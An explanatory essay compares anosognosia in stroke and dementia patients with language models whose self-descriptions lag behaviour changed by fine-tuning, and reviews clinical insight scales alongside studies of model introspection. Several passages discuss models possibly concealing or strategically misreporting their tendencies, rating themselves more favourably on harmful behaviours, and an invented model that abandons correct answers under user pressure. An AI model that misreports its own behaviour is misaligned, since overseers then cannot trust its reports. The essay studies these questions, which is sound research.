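# When a system's self-model fails to track its changed behaviour

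## What it means for a self-description to fall behind behaviour

Anosognosia is a complete or partial lack of awareness of one's own illness or disability. Pia and Berti (2015), in *Anosognosia*, trace the word to the neurologist Joseph Babinski, who introduced it in 1914 for patients who seemed unaware of a paralysis on one side of the body. Clinicians have since extended it to unawareness of blindness, memory loss, dementia and mental illness. A similar question arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers change a model's behaviour by training it further, and the question is whether the model's account of its own behaviour changes too.

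A patient known as CR, who had hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) on her left side, shows the clinical problem. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) quotes the published description, which reports that CR never brought up the paralysis herself and that whenever doctors mentioned the arm, she told them it worked normally. If they then asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds "appeared to be satisfied with her performance".

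In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how four language models behaved in a range of situations, then trained each model on the record of its own behaviour to predict what it would do. The training improved the predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the tuned model "partly describes the model it used to be". A prediction could fit the model's behaviour before training but not after.

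In both cases behaviour changed while the self-description still reflected an earlier state. But CR lost an ability through injury, whereas the models gained new tendencies through deliberate training, without damage. CR's claim had been true for a lifetime before the injury, but a language model may never have had an accurate self-description. CR could also look at the arm, while a model in a new conversation cannot see its earlier ones unless someone supplies them. The comparison does not assume that a model is conscious or ill.

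### How training changes a model, and what it leaves alone

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on new examples or rewards. With examples, the training program works out which small adjustment to each weight would make the desired text more probable, applies the adjustments and repeats. With rewards, the model produces several answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the adjustments make the higher-scoring answers more probable.

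Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments use a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. For a table of weights W, the model computes with W + sBA instead, where B and A are two thin tables of added weights and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Training these added weights is often enough to change the model's behaviour a great deal.

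In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, for example, Agarwal (2026) had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write recipes for 900 dishes, mechanically swapped out five ingredients (garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar), and trained a LoRA adapter on the edited recipes. No prompt mentioned a rule. On 100 new dishes, the share of the model's ingredient lists that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients that a traditional chef would use it would avoid, it named on average 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

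The result is less odd than it looks, because such training adjusts the model only to make the recipe text more probable. The calculation doesn't include the model's answer to "what do you avoid?", so no adjustment is made to keep that answer true. A model's statements about itself are outputs too, and developers train them with other examples at another time. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) documents this for OLMo 2 1B, another small open model, using the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have". The probability of the continuation "feelings" was 0.0013 after pretraining on four trillion tokens and 0.246 after fine-tuning on a further 0.65 billion.

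The self-description can still change too, because the same weights produce both it and the recipes, and a change made for one can affect the other. Some fine-tuned models describe what they have learned, including models with emergent misalignment, a broad harmfulness that can follow training on narrow, flawed data. But as Blandfort and Pawar point out, the usual training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

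### Measuring the gap

A self-report is what a person or model states about its own state or behaviour when asked. A self-model is whatever produces a person's or model's descriptions and predictions of itself. Clinicians use the term in a related sense. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* applies it to the mechanisms by which people anticipate and verify their own actions. In psychiatry, insight is a patient's awareness of being ill, of the symptoms and of the need for treatment, and it comes in degrees.

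The simplest measure of a faulty self-report is the discrepancy score:

discrepancy score = self-rating − outside measurement

Clinicians often use a relative's rating as the outside measurement. In *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Formica, De Salvo and colleagues (2022) used a scale on which zero means that the patient and carer fully agree. Blandfort and Pawar similarly calculate the difference between predicted and measured rates of behaviour for models.

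A discrepancy score describes one moment. Whether a self-report has followed a change is a separate matter, and it needs measurements from before and after:

change score = (report after − report before) ÷ (behaviour after − behaviour before)

A score of 1 means that the report moved as far as the behaviour did, and 0 means that it did not move. (If the behaviour barely changed, the division mostly magnifies noise.)

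In an invented example, model A answers factual questions correctly and a user then objects. The model abandons its correct answer in 10% of cases before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. When asked how often it does this, it estimates 10% both times. Models B and C, also invented, change their behaviour in the same way but give different estimates.

| Invented model | Gives in, before and after | Own estimate, before and after | Discrepancy, before and after (points) | Change score |
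|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 0, −50 | 0 |
| B | 10%, 60% | 40%, 90% | +30, +30 | 1 |
| C | 10%, 60% | 60%, 60% | +50, 0 | 0 |

Model B's self-description always gets its level wrong but tracks the change perfectly. Model C's self-description looks accurate to anyone who tests the model only after training, even though its answer never changed. Doctors usually have only the later measurement too, since few patients rated their own abilities before the stroke. Developers can keep the old weights and test both versions, so the change score is easier to obtain for a model than for a patient.

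### Five causes of a wrong self-report

Model A's estimate of 10% could have any of five causes, and the two scores cannot tell them apart.

**No trace of the change exists.** Training always changes the weights, but a self-report can draw only on traces in the text in front of the model or in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering. Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, did this for quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits and can degrade its performance. Given text written by the full and compressed versions of a model, their classifier identified the right version just under 40% of the time, while guessing among the three versions would give 33%. The classifier found almost no trace in the text, but this is only moderate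 evidence that none exists, because the information may be in a form that a simple classifier cannot use. A successful probe also needs to be compared with a baseline. One of Agarwal's probes predicted with 83.8% accuracy which ingredients a recipe would omit, but a rule that ignored the activations scored 77.4%.

Blandfort and Pawar's reading of the results gives a reason to think model A's problem might be of this kind. They suggest that the answer to a single prompt forms within one run of the calculation, where the model could report it, while a rate across many situations exists only as a tendency of the weights and appears in no single run. They have not tested this directly.

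**The change is detectable, but the self-report misses it.** The evidence may come from a probe or from an indirect sign in behaviour. Izawa and colleagues' classifier, when applied to activations instead of text, identified the version with nearly 100% accuracy from the first compressed layer on, yet the models could not reliably report whether they were compressed. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes a clinical counterpart in patients who deny their paralysis but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb.

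Whether a model can accurately report a trained change in its behaviour may depend on which layers store that change. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used LoRA adapters to train models to choose products on behalf of fictional characters with hidden preferences, and separately asked the models to state those preferences. In models that reported accurately, the adapter's importance for both choosing and reporting peaked at layer 38 of 64. In models that chose well but reported badly, its importance for reporting also peaked at layer 38, but its importance for choosing peaked at layer 49, which may be too late for the reporting machinery to use.

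**The system does not update an old belief.** According to StatPearls' *Anosognosia*, a clinical reference entry, the condition probably arises because patients cannot fit new information about their deficit into their existing self-image. In its simplest form, updating is a weighted average, new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate), where k runs from 0 to 1 and rises with trust in the evidence. If model A's old estimate is 10%, the evidence indicates 60% and k is 0.1, the new estimate is only 15%. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* built a task on this principle to examine whether 26 patients with right-hemisphere strokes give too much weight to prior beliefs and too little to their senses.

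One can distinguish a stuck belief from a blocked trace by showing model A a hundred transcripts of its own conversations. If the information had failed to reach the report, reading it as text should correct model A's estimate of how often it gives in. If model A correctly marks 60 of the transcripts as cases of giving in but still estimates 10%, it has received the evidence without updating its belief. The test requires transcripts that contain the trace. Izawa and colleagues gave models their own text to inspect and saw no consistent improvement, but that text held almost no sign of compression, so the result is weak evidence about updating.

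**The change is known but denied or concealed.** One sign of this is an answer that changes with the stakes while the evidence stays the same. StatPearls distinguishes anosognosia from denial as a psychological defence, in which a patient may acknowledge a deficit but minimise its consequences and avoid treatment. With models, one can vary the consequences of an admission. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment, in which the respondent states only how many items on a list are true, so no single admission is visible. It revealed no hidden knowledge in the cases where direct questions had failed. However, on six tests where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. That looks more like a habit of favourable self-description than deliberate concealment, although Blandfort and Pawar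 acknowledge that their tests cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

**The change is registered but given no weight.** Neurologists use the term anosodiaphoria for patients who admit a deficit but show no concern about it. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) describes a 69-year-old woman with complete paralysis on the left who did not mention her arm until the doctors pressed her. She then said that it did not move well, adding "but anyway I'm not left-handed". She had registered the deficit at least in part, unlike another patient in the study who, when asked whether he could move his left hand, seized it with his right and shook it vigorously. For a model, the test has to be whether it uses the information, not whether it feels concern. Suppose model A answers 60% to the direct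 question but, when asked whether it can safely check facts for argumentative users, replies as it did before training. It can then report the change when asked directly, but it does not use that information in its other answers.

### Accurate reports and introspective ones

A correct self-report can also mislead. Model C gave the same estimate, 60%, before and after its behaviour changed, and the second estimate was right by luck. More often, correct answers come from general knowledge. A model that has read a lot about AI assistants can guess that they often give in to users, and that guess will often be true of the model itself. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked how they would behave, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.24. It was 0.28 when they asked how capable AI agents in general would behave. Patients can also pick up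 correct answers from other people. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) warns that people who sit the same interview repeatedly may learn the replies their doctors expect.

Atkinson and colleagues count a self-report as introspection only if it is accurate and also grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. They drew their characters' preferences at random so that models could not use general knowledge to work out, for example, how much weight Gregor Samsa gives to the noise of a washing machine. They estimated how much choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of each adapter. Average similarity was 0.34 among 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 among 32 with inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlap, so the measure cannot show whether a single model's reports are grounded.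 A model with accurate reports and low similarity might be what they call a "correct confabulator", one whose true statements have no connection with the behaviour they describe.

Others require privileged access, meaning that a model should be able to report something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence could not. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models by comparing their answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assign to strings of words. A model's answers tended to fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's, but similarity between models largely explained the advantage.

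For model C, it takes less work to train its behaviour back down to 10% and ask again. If the answer is still 60%, the earlier match was a coincidence. If the answer also falls, coincidence is a poor explanation, but one would still have to rule out that model C inferred the change from something in the conversation.

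## How clinicians measure a patient's insight

Clinicians measure insight by comparing what patients report with an outside standard, such as a neurological examination, a carer's ratings, a test result or a diagnosis. The result depends heavily on which standard and questions they choose. Karnath and Baier, in *Anosognosia for hemiparesis and hemiplegia*, note that estimates of the share of acute stroke patients who are unaware of their weakness or paralysis range from 7% to 77%.

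### Interviews about paralysis

Many studies use a four-grade scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. The examiner starts with a general question about the patient's complaints, then asks about the limbs, and finally demonstrates the weakness. Beccherle and colleagues give the grades:

| Grade | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis |
|---|---|
| 0 | After the general question |
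| 1 | After a specific question about the strength of the limbs |
| 2 | After the examiner demonstrates it with routine neurological tests |
| 3 | Never |

The interview needs no equipment, so it suits patients who cannot leave their beds. Its weak point is grade 1 of Bisiach's scale, which counts patients as mildly anosognosic if they acknowledge their weakness only when asked about their limbs. In 2005 Baier and Karnath used the scale with 128 acute stroke patients and found that 94% of those in grade 1 had other neurological deficits and had mentioned those instead. But failing to mention the weakness can also be a sign of anosognosia. *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* describes one of Babinski's first patients, who complained of an old phlebitis (an inflamed vein) while unaware of the paralysis. The examiner has to ask about the limbs to tell these cases apart.

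Later interviews added tasks and finer scoring. Berti and colleagues (1996) asked patients who denied their paralysis to touch the examiner's hand with their left hand, and then say whether they had done it. Feinberg and colleagues (2000) scored the answers to ten questions at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. In one question, the examiner said that the doctors had found some paralysis in the arm and asked whether the patient agreed. Marcel and colleagues (2004) asked patients to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could currently do two-handed tasks, such as tying a knot. Patients who overestimated their ability then tried the task and answered again. The most comprehensive instrument is the motor unawareness assessment, a 40-item battery that its developers tested on 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. It has separate cut-offs for explicit awareness and emotional reactions, which can help distinguish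 anosodiaphoria from anosognosia.

Della Sala, Cocchini and colleagues (2009) introduced a picture-based test in *Vata-m*. The drawings show eight tasks that need both hands and four that need both legs. The patient rates their difficulty with each task from 0 (no problem) to 3 (a severe problem), by pointing if necessary, and a carer rates the patient on the same tasks. The score is the carer's total minus the patient's. A score below 3.8 counts as aware, 3.8 to 8 as mild anosognosia, 8.1 to 16 as moderate and anything higher as severe. The test also includes some one-handed and some impossible actions, with obvious answers, to catch patients who are not following the instructions.

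### Working out a discrepancy score

Della Sala, Cocchini and colleagues, in *VATA-ADL*, applied the same design to 18 everyday activities, among them taking a bath, watering plants and getting in and out of a car. The patient and an informant each give a total between 0 and 54:

discrepancy = informant's total − patient's total

Because the points measure difficulty, the score is the informant's rating minus the patient's, instead of the usual self-rating minus outside measurement. A positive score still means that patients think they can do more than the informant thinks they can.

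Two honest people will rarely give identical ratings, so the test needs a margin for ordinary disagreement. Della Sala and colleagues estimated it from 18 patients who each had two informants, one from the patient's personal circle and one professional. The standard deviation of the disagreement was 2.27 points. They then used a formula for small samples, with t = 2.90, the value for 17 degrees of freedom that leaves 1% of cases outside the limits:

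cut-off = t × 2.27 × √(19 ÷ 18) ≈ 6.8

Of 80 patients tested more than a month after a stroke, 39 scored above +6.8 and 9 scored below −6.8. The remaining 32 counted as aware.

Two invented patients show how much a total can hide.

| Invented patient | Six outdoor activities (patient, carer) | Twelve other activities (patient, carer) | Total (patient, carer) | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Hall | 0, 18 | 4, 4 | 4, 22 | +18 |
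| Mrs Reed | 6, 12 | 12, 24 | 18, 36 | +18 |

Mr Hall and Mrs Reed both score about 18.6, the average for the 39 overestimators. Mr Hall says he has no trouble crossing the road or using the bus. His wife thinks he cannot do either, though they agree about everything else. Mrs Reed rates every activity 1, while her daughter rates each one 2. Mrs Reed knows she has difficulty with all of them, and the gap may just mean that her daughter is a harsher judge. Mr Hall's case is probably more worrying. In the real study, too, crossing the road, taking medication, shopping and using public transport were among the activities where patients most overestimated their ability.

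The total also depends on how disabled the patient is. A patient whose carer gives only 6 points cannot score above +6, and so counts as aware even after denying every difficulty. Severely disabled patients have a lot of room to overestimate their abilities and almost none to underestimate them, so even random answers would make the most disabled patients seem the least aware. Della Sala and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude only that their patients were generally poor at judging themselves. The correlation between patients' and informants' ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.98 between two informants' ratings.

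### Questionnaires in dementia and brain injury

Dementia has no visible sign like a paralysed arm that a clinician can point to, and the patient may not remember yesterday's mistakes, so clinicians rely heavily on someone who sees the patient every day. The Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia (AQ-D) has 30 questions about memory, daily activities, interests and mood, such as whether the patient has trouble remembering dates. According to *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer’s disease*, the patient and carer each answer from 0 (never) to 3 (always), and the score is the carer's total minus the patient's.

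The Patient Competency Rating Scale, which George Prigatano developed for people with brain injuries, also has 30 items. The patient and a relative each rate, from 1 to 5, how easily the patient can do things like prepare a meal, so each total lies between 30 and 150. Coddaire, McElvogue and Stokes (2025) gave the scale to 36 older people and their relatives for *Neuropsychological correlates of reduced self-awareness of functional competency*.

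| Group | Average self-rating | Average relative's rating | Self minus relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory complaints without marked impairment (10 people) | 121.1 | 126.9 | −5.8 |
| Mild cognitive impairment (16) | 127.2 | 116.4 | +10.8 |
| Probable early Alzheimer's disease (10) | 118.7 | 103.6 | +15.1 |

The self-ratings barely differ, while the relatives' ratings drop by 23 points from the first group to the last. The groups contain different people, so the table cannot show that anyone's self-rating stayed stable as they declined. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* (Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues, 2021) describes better evidence from a study by Hanseeuw and colleagues that followed people over time. Relatives and friends reported increasing difficulties as the disease advanced, while the patients' own ratings stayed stable. Patients like these have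 a change score near 0.

Before their impairment became measurable, people in that study reported more problems than those close to them did. Later they reported fewer, so at some point the two sets of ratings must have matched. A doctor who tested them only at that point would have found perfect insight, as with the invented model C.

### Psychiatric scales

A carer can see someone fail to button a shirt, but nobody else can hear the voices a patient hears, so psychiatric scales mostly measure insight against the clinician's diagnosis.

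Psychiatrists used to treat insight as something a patient either had or lacked. *The assessment of insight across cultures* cites the International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia, in which 97% of patients lacked insight. A measure that puts nearly everyone in the same category is of little use for telling patients apart or following their progress. In 1990 the psychiatrist Anthony David split insight into three components: recognising that one has a mental illness, relabelling psychotic experiences as abnormal, and accepting treatment. A patient might have one component without another, for example by taking medication while still believing that the voices they hear are their neighbours'.

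Clinicians can score these components in an interview using David's Schedule for Assessment of Insight. The interviewer asks "Do you think you have an illness?" and, if the patient says yes, asks whether it is a mental illness and how the patient explains it. *Neurological basis of poor insight in psychosis* describes an expanded version that adds questions about emotional changes and the illness's harmful effects.

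The Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder (SUMD), by Xavier Amador and colleagues, is more detailed. The interviewer rates the patient's awareness of having a disorder, of the benefits of treatment and of the social consequences, on a scale from 1 (aware) to 5 (unaware). The interviewer also rates the patient's awareness of individual symptoms and, separately, attribution, which is how the patient explains them. A man who knows that his thoughts are muddled but blames a poisoned water supply would get a good rating for awareness but a poor one for attribution.

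Aaron Beck and colleagues published the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale in 2004. It measures how patients treat their own beliefs. Patients rate their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 3. Nine concern self-reflectiveness, such as whether some experiences that seemed real might have been imagined. The other six concern self-certainty, such as trust in one's own interpretations.

cognitive insight = self-reflectiveness − self-certainty

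A patient who scores 15 and 12 gets the same result, 3, as one who scores 6 and 3, although the first is much more certain and much more reflective. Because the whole scale is a self-report, it measures how open-minded patients think they are, without comparing their answers to any outside standard.

*Removing Compliance* argues that interview scales reward patients for agreeing with their doctors. On one scale, a patient gains points for accepting the statement "I am ill" and for rejecting "There is nothing wrong with me". Someone who agrees just to get home sooner would score well, while someone who describes all their symptoms accurately but explains them in religious terms would lose points. I think this objection is strongest against scales that give only a total score. Separate scores for symptoms, explanations and treatment at least show where patient and doctor disagree, though they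 cannot show that the doctor is right.

### Predictions and confidence

A test score avoids both the relative and the diagnosis. The examiner asks patients how well they expect to do on a test, or how well they think they did, and compares the estimate with the result. Cacciamani and colleagues give a formula from Hannesdottir and Morris:

error = (estimated score − actual score) ÷ maximum score × 100

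Suppose a patient expects to remember 12 of 15 words and remembers 3. Her error is 9 words, or 60% of the list. If she guesses afterwards that she remembered 6, the error falls to 20%, so she noticed much of her failure as it happened. The drawback of comparing guesses with scores is that few people know how many words they ought to remember, and a healthy person might also guess badly on an unfamiliar test.

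*Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of measure in the same 27 patients. A clinician rated four areas of awareness from 0 to 2, patients and carers completed the AQ-D, and patients judged their own performance on five tests. The clinician's rating and the AQ-D correlated at 0.61. The AQ-D's correlations with the five self-judgements ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and two of the self-judgements, both on tests of planning and self-control, were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). With 27 patients these figures are imprecise, but they give little reason to treat the measures as interchangeable.

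Confidence ratings give more detail, because the patient supplies one for every answer. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) distinguishes bias, a person's overall level of confidence, from sensitivity, which is how well confidence tracks accuracy. For example, two people might each get half the answers right, one with 85% confidence every time and the other with 95% confidence when right and 75% when wrong. Both average 85%, which is far too high, but the second person's confidence still helps to identify the mistakes.

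### How many patients lack insight

Much of the variation in reported rates, from 7% to 77%, comes from the cut-off, though rates still vary under a strict one. When researchers count only grades 2 and 3 on Bisiach's scale, Karnath and Baier find rates between 10% and 18% in unselected samples of acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, give a wider range of 10% to 32% under the strict cut-off for patients with right-hemisphere damage.

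The measured rate of anosognosia can also depend on the test. Simioni and colleagues describe a 2009 study of 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage, many of whom had aphasia, a loss of language. Only 20 could be assessed with a spoken interview, which identified anosognosia in 2 (10%). The VATA-m, a picture test, could assess 30 and identified it in 12 (40%). This fourfold difference could reflect greater sensitivity, the inclusion of ten more patients, or both. If the 30 included everyone from the interview, and all ten additional patients were unaware, the two methods would have found the same number among the original 20. That extreme is unlikely, but the percentages alone don't show how much of the difference is due to sensitivity.

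The measured rate of anosognosia usually falls with time after a stroke. In a 2010 study of patients with right-hemisphere strokes, Vocat, Staub and colleagues found anosognosia for paralysis in 32% after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Yet 49% of the patients in the VATA-ADL study overestimated their abilities more than a month after the stroke. The two results are compatible because a person can learn that an arm is paralysed and still misjudge how that affects shopping or cooking.

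Unawareness tends to grow with time in Alzheimer's disease. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* reports it in 20% to 80% of patients with dementia, depending on method and severity. StatPearls gives 60% for mild cognitive impairment, while Hulbig gives 20% to 30% for a group that also includes early Alzheimer's disease. StatPearls also reports anosognosia or a severe lack of insight in 50% to 90% of people with schizophrenia and about 40% of those with bipolar disorder. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the instrument and cut-off used for each.

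### Where the measures fail, and what clinicians do about it

Della Sala and colleagues point out that carers acting as informants may rate patients too harshly if they compare patients with themselves, or too kindly if they refuse to accept the illness. Anxiety, depression and the burden of care can also distort their answers. The correlation of 0.98 between two informants shows only that they agreed, since both could share the same mistaken view. However, Coddaire and colleagues cite several studies in which relatives' ratings tended to match patients' test results.

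One remedy is to replace the relative with an observer who has less at stake. In *Anosognosia in hoarding disorder*, 71 people rated the clutter in their homes against a set of pictures, and independent evaluators then visited and rated it against the same pictures. Another remedy is to combine methods. *Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease* (2025) used clinicians' judgement, the gap between self-ratings and those of someone close, and the gap between predicted and actual performance. A poor result on any one of these was enough for a diagnosis of anosognosia. This rule misses fewer cases, but each added test increases the chance of a false positive.

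Examiners can assess patients with aphasia by using pictures and letting them answer by pointing. The VATA-ADL examiners also placed each picture on the patient's unaffected side, so that patients who ignore one side of space would not miss it.

Patients often give conflicting answers to general and specific questions. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who admit that a hand is hard to move but say they manage daily life without any problem. In the errand choice test, instead of giving ratings, patients choose which of two tasks would be easier for them now, such as combing their hair (one hand) or folding a sheet of paper (two hands). Among 73 patients with brain damage, 31% misjudged how hard the tasks would be for them. The patients judged the complexity of the actions themselves as well as healthy people did, so a general failure to understand the tasks is an unlikely explanation.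 Some patients did well on this test and badly on the VATA-m, or the reverse.

A discrepancy score cannot distinguish ignorance from denial. Mr Hall would get the same +18 if he knew he couldn't cross the road but said he could because he feared being sent to a care home. Some scales also conflate the two. StatPearls lists a four-grade scale for dementia on which grade 3 is being unaware of any memory problem and grade 4 is angrily insisting that there is none, which treats angry denial as a more severe lack of awareness.

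Clinicians try to get round this by asking about the same disability in a different way. Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well the examiner could tie a knot "if I were in your present state", which lets a patient recognise the disability without admitting to it. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran (1996) gave patients a fake injection as a harmless explanation for an arm that doesn't move. A patient who then reports the paralysis may have had some knowledge of it all along, or may just believe the doctor, so the test needs a comparison with the healthy arm. Patients' actions can also be evidence of awareness that they do not report.

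### Designing a self-report test

These difficulties suggest four requirements for any test of self-report in patients or language models. The first is an outside criterion whose own error is known. Della Sala and colleagues needed the second informants to tell whether a 5-point gap was anosognosia or ordinary disagreement.

The items should be about specific, observable actions. A carer or therapist can check a patient's answer to "Would you have difficulty crossing the road?", whereas "Do you have any problems?" leaves the patient to decide what counts as a problem. Clinicians should keep the result for each item alongside the total, because the total alone does not distinguish Mr Hall from Mrs Reed.

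Check questions need obvious answers at both ends of the scale. The VATA-ADL includes questions about easy tasks (recognising oneself in a mirror, hearing a loudspeaker) and very hard ones (pulling a lorry, swinging on a trapeze). A patient who answers "no problem" to everything will get the questions about hard tasks wrong. Six of 61 healthy older people also got at least one check question wrong, as did some of the informants.

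Finally, clinicians need to repeat the test, because awareness of paralysis can come and go within minutes. *Anosognosia is associated with increased prevalence and faster development of neuropsychiatric symptoms* counted people as anosognosic only if they showed a stable pattern across follow-up visits. A visit fitted the pattern if the study partner rated the participant's difficulties at 2.5 or more out of 4 and the participant rated them below 2.5. Repeating the test makes one unusual day less likely to decide the result, but it doesn't correct for a cutoff that ignores the size of the gap between the ratings. Ratings of 2.5 and 2.4 qualify, while 2.4 and 1.0 do not. Patients may also learn the expected replies, so later rounds should use new items of similar difficulty. The tester also has to repeat the outside measurement each time, since a patient whose answers have become more accurate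 may have gained insight or may simply have recovered the use of the arm.

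## Ways in which patients' awareness comes apart

A patient may deny that her arm is paralysed but describe her memory problems accurately, or deny the paralysis in words but allow for it when she picks up a tray. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation, meaning that a person has lost one ability and kept another. A single dissociation may show only that one test is harder than the other. A double dissociation, where some patients fail only the first test and others only the second, is better evidence that the two abilities are separate, because a difference in difficulty cannot explain both patterns.

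Even a real dissociation does not establish what the patient knows. She may have hidden knowledge of the paralysis that something keeps out of her answers. She may have only partial knowledge, such as that the arm is weak but not that she can no longer drive. Or she may have picked up a habit, such as reaching for the middle of a tray, that does not require any belief about the arm.

### One deficit but not another

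Strokes in the right half of the brain often cause neglect, a failure to notice things on the left, as well as weakness of the left arm and leg. Jehkonen and colleagues (2000) assessed 57 patients soon after such a stroke. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, reports that ten of them knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and two knew about their neglect but not their weakness. If a stroke switched off awareness of illness in general, patients would lose both kinds of awareness together. Only two patients showed the second pattern, though, so a couple of misjudged interviews could have produced the double dissociation.

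Other studies also found the imbalance between ten and two, which makes it easier to trust. In three that Gainotti compares, between 26% and 33% of patients with right-hemisphere damage were unaware of their paralysis, while between 47% and 88% of those with neglect or visual loss were unaware of those problems. Gainotti argues that the right hemisphere works more automatically and less consciously than the left, so people have little insight into the automatic processes that neglect disrupts. A simpler possible explanation is that patients can see that an arm isn't moving, but someone who misses the left half of a page sees nothing wrong with it. Gainotti notes that even examiners need special tests to detect neglect.

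Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, asked 64 stroke patients to estimate their verbal fluency and short-term memory before and after tests of both. Most of those who denied their paralysis did not overestimate these other abilities, which counts against explaining anosognosia as general boastfulness or a wish to seem well.

Awareness can also differ between a patient's paralysed limbs. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients*, studied 12 patients with anosognosia for a paralysed arm. Three were less aware of the paralysis in the arm than in the leg, and five were less aware of it in the leg. Four of the 12 were fully aware of all their non-motor problems. If anosognosia is a psychological defence against a painful truth, it is hard to see why someone would admit that the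 arm is paralysed but not the leg. A supporter of that view could reply that people defend themselves against whichever loss hurts most, but this reply needs evidence about which losses each patient minded.

Knowing about a paralysis is also different from knowing what it prevents. Marcel and colleagues found that the two usually go together, but that unawareness of the consequences is more common and lasts longer than unawareness of the paralysis itself. One of Moro and colleagues' patients, TD, answered every question about his arm and leg correctly, but did not recognise how the paralysis affected any of the four everyday activities in the interview (using a knife and fork, dressing, washing and walking). TD had partial knowledge, because he knew he was paralysed but did not work out what followed from it. His answers can be explained without assuming a hidden store of information.

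Patients also differ in whether they notice that a movement has failed. Some of Marcel and colleagues' patients did not notice, while others noticed but soon forgot and seemed unable to revise their long-term knowledge of their bodies. This second group resembles the invented model that reads transcripts of its own mistakes correctly and then repeats its old estimate. In *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018) suggest that these patients rely on general knowledge that arms can move and on memories from before the stroke. They suggest that patients who insist they have just moved, by contrast, have lost the ability to monitor movements as they happen.

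### What patients say and what they do

The psychologist Daniel Schacter defined implicit awareness as "knowledge that is expressed in task performances unintentionally", with little or no conscious experience of it. This definition assumes that the behaviour comes from knowledge, which is the point in dispute. A safer definition is behaviour that is sensitive to a deficit the person does not report, which leaves the source of the sensitivity as a separate question. Bottini and colleagues quote an old clinical observation that patients who deny their paralysis seldom object to staying in bed. This may be implicit awareness, or the patients may be following nurses' instructions, as people in hospital generally do.

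Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, looked for better evidence in 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage. They used the VATA-m picture test to measure what the patients said, and a series of tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one to measure what they did. Patients with anosognosia tended to approach the tasks as if they could use both hands, so most of them acted consistently with what they said. In some patients, however, actions and statements did not match.

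Moro and colleagues combined both measures in one task. They showed each patient five large objects (a wooden rod, a basin, an umbrella, a tea tray with six glasses and a saucepan) and asked how many hands the patient would use to lift each one and hold it level. If the patient said two, the examiner demonstrated a two-handed lift and asked the patient to do it. A person with one working hand has to grasp the middle of the object, whereas someone who expects the left hand to help will grasp the right end. The researchers measured where the right hand landed, with 0% for the right end and 50% for the centre, and counted an average above 25% as implicit awareness.

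| Patients | Hands they said they would use | Average position of right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Five who knew of their paralysis but had neglect | One | 43–50% |
| Five with anosognosia, counted as implicitly aware | Two | 25–40% |
| Five with anosognosia who moved inwards only for some objects, mostly the longest | Two | 9–20% |
| Two with anosognosia who never moved inwards | Two | 0% |

The patients in the top row show that neglect alone does not push the hand to the right-hand end. A difference in task difficulty cannot explain the split between words and action either, because both concerned the same lift. But the five implicitly aware patients did not act like the patients who knew of their paralysis. Their hands landed at about 30% on average, compared with 47% for those who knew, and one of the five passed the cut-off with 25.2%.

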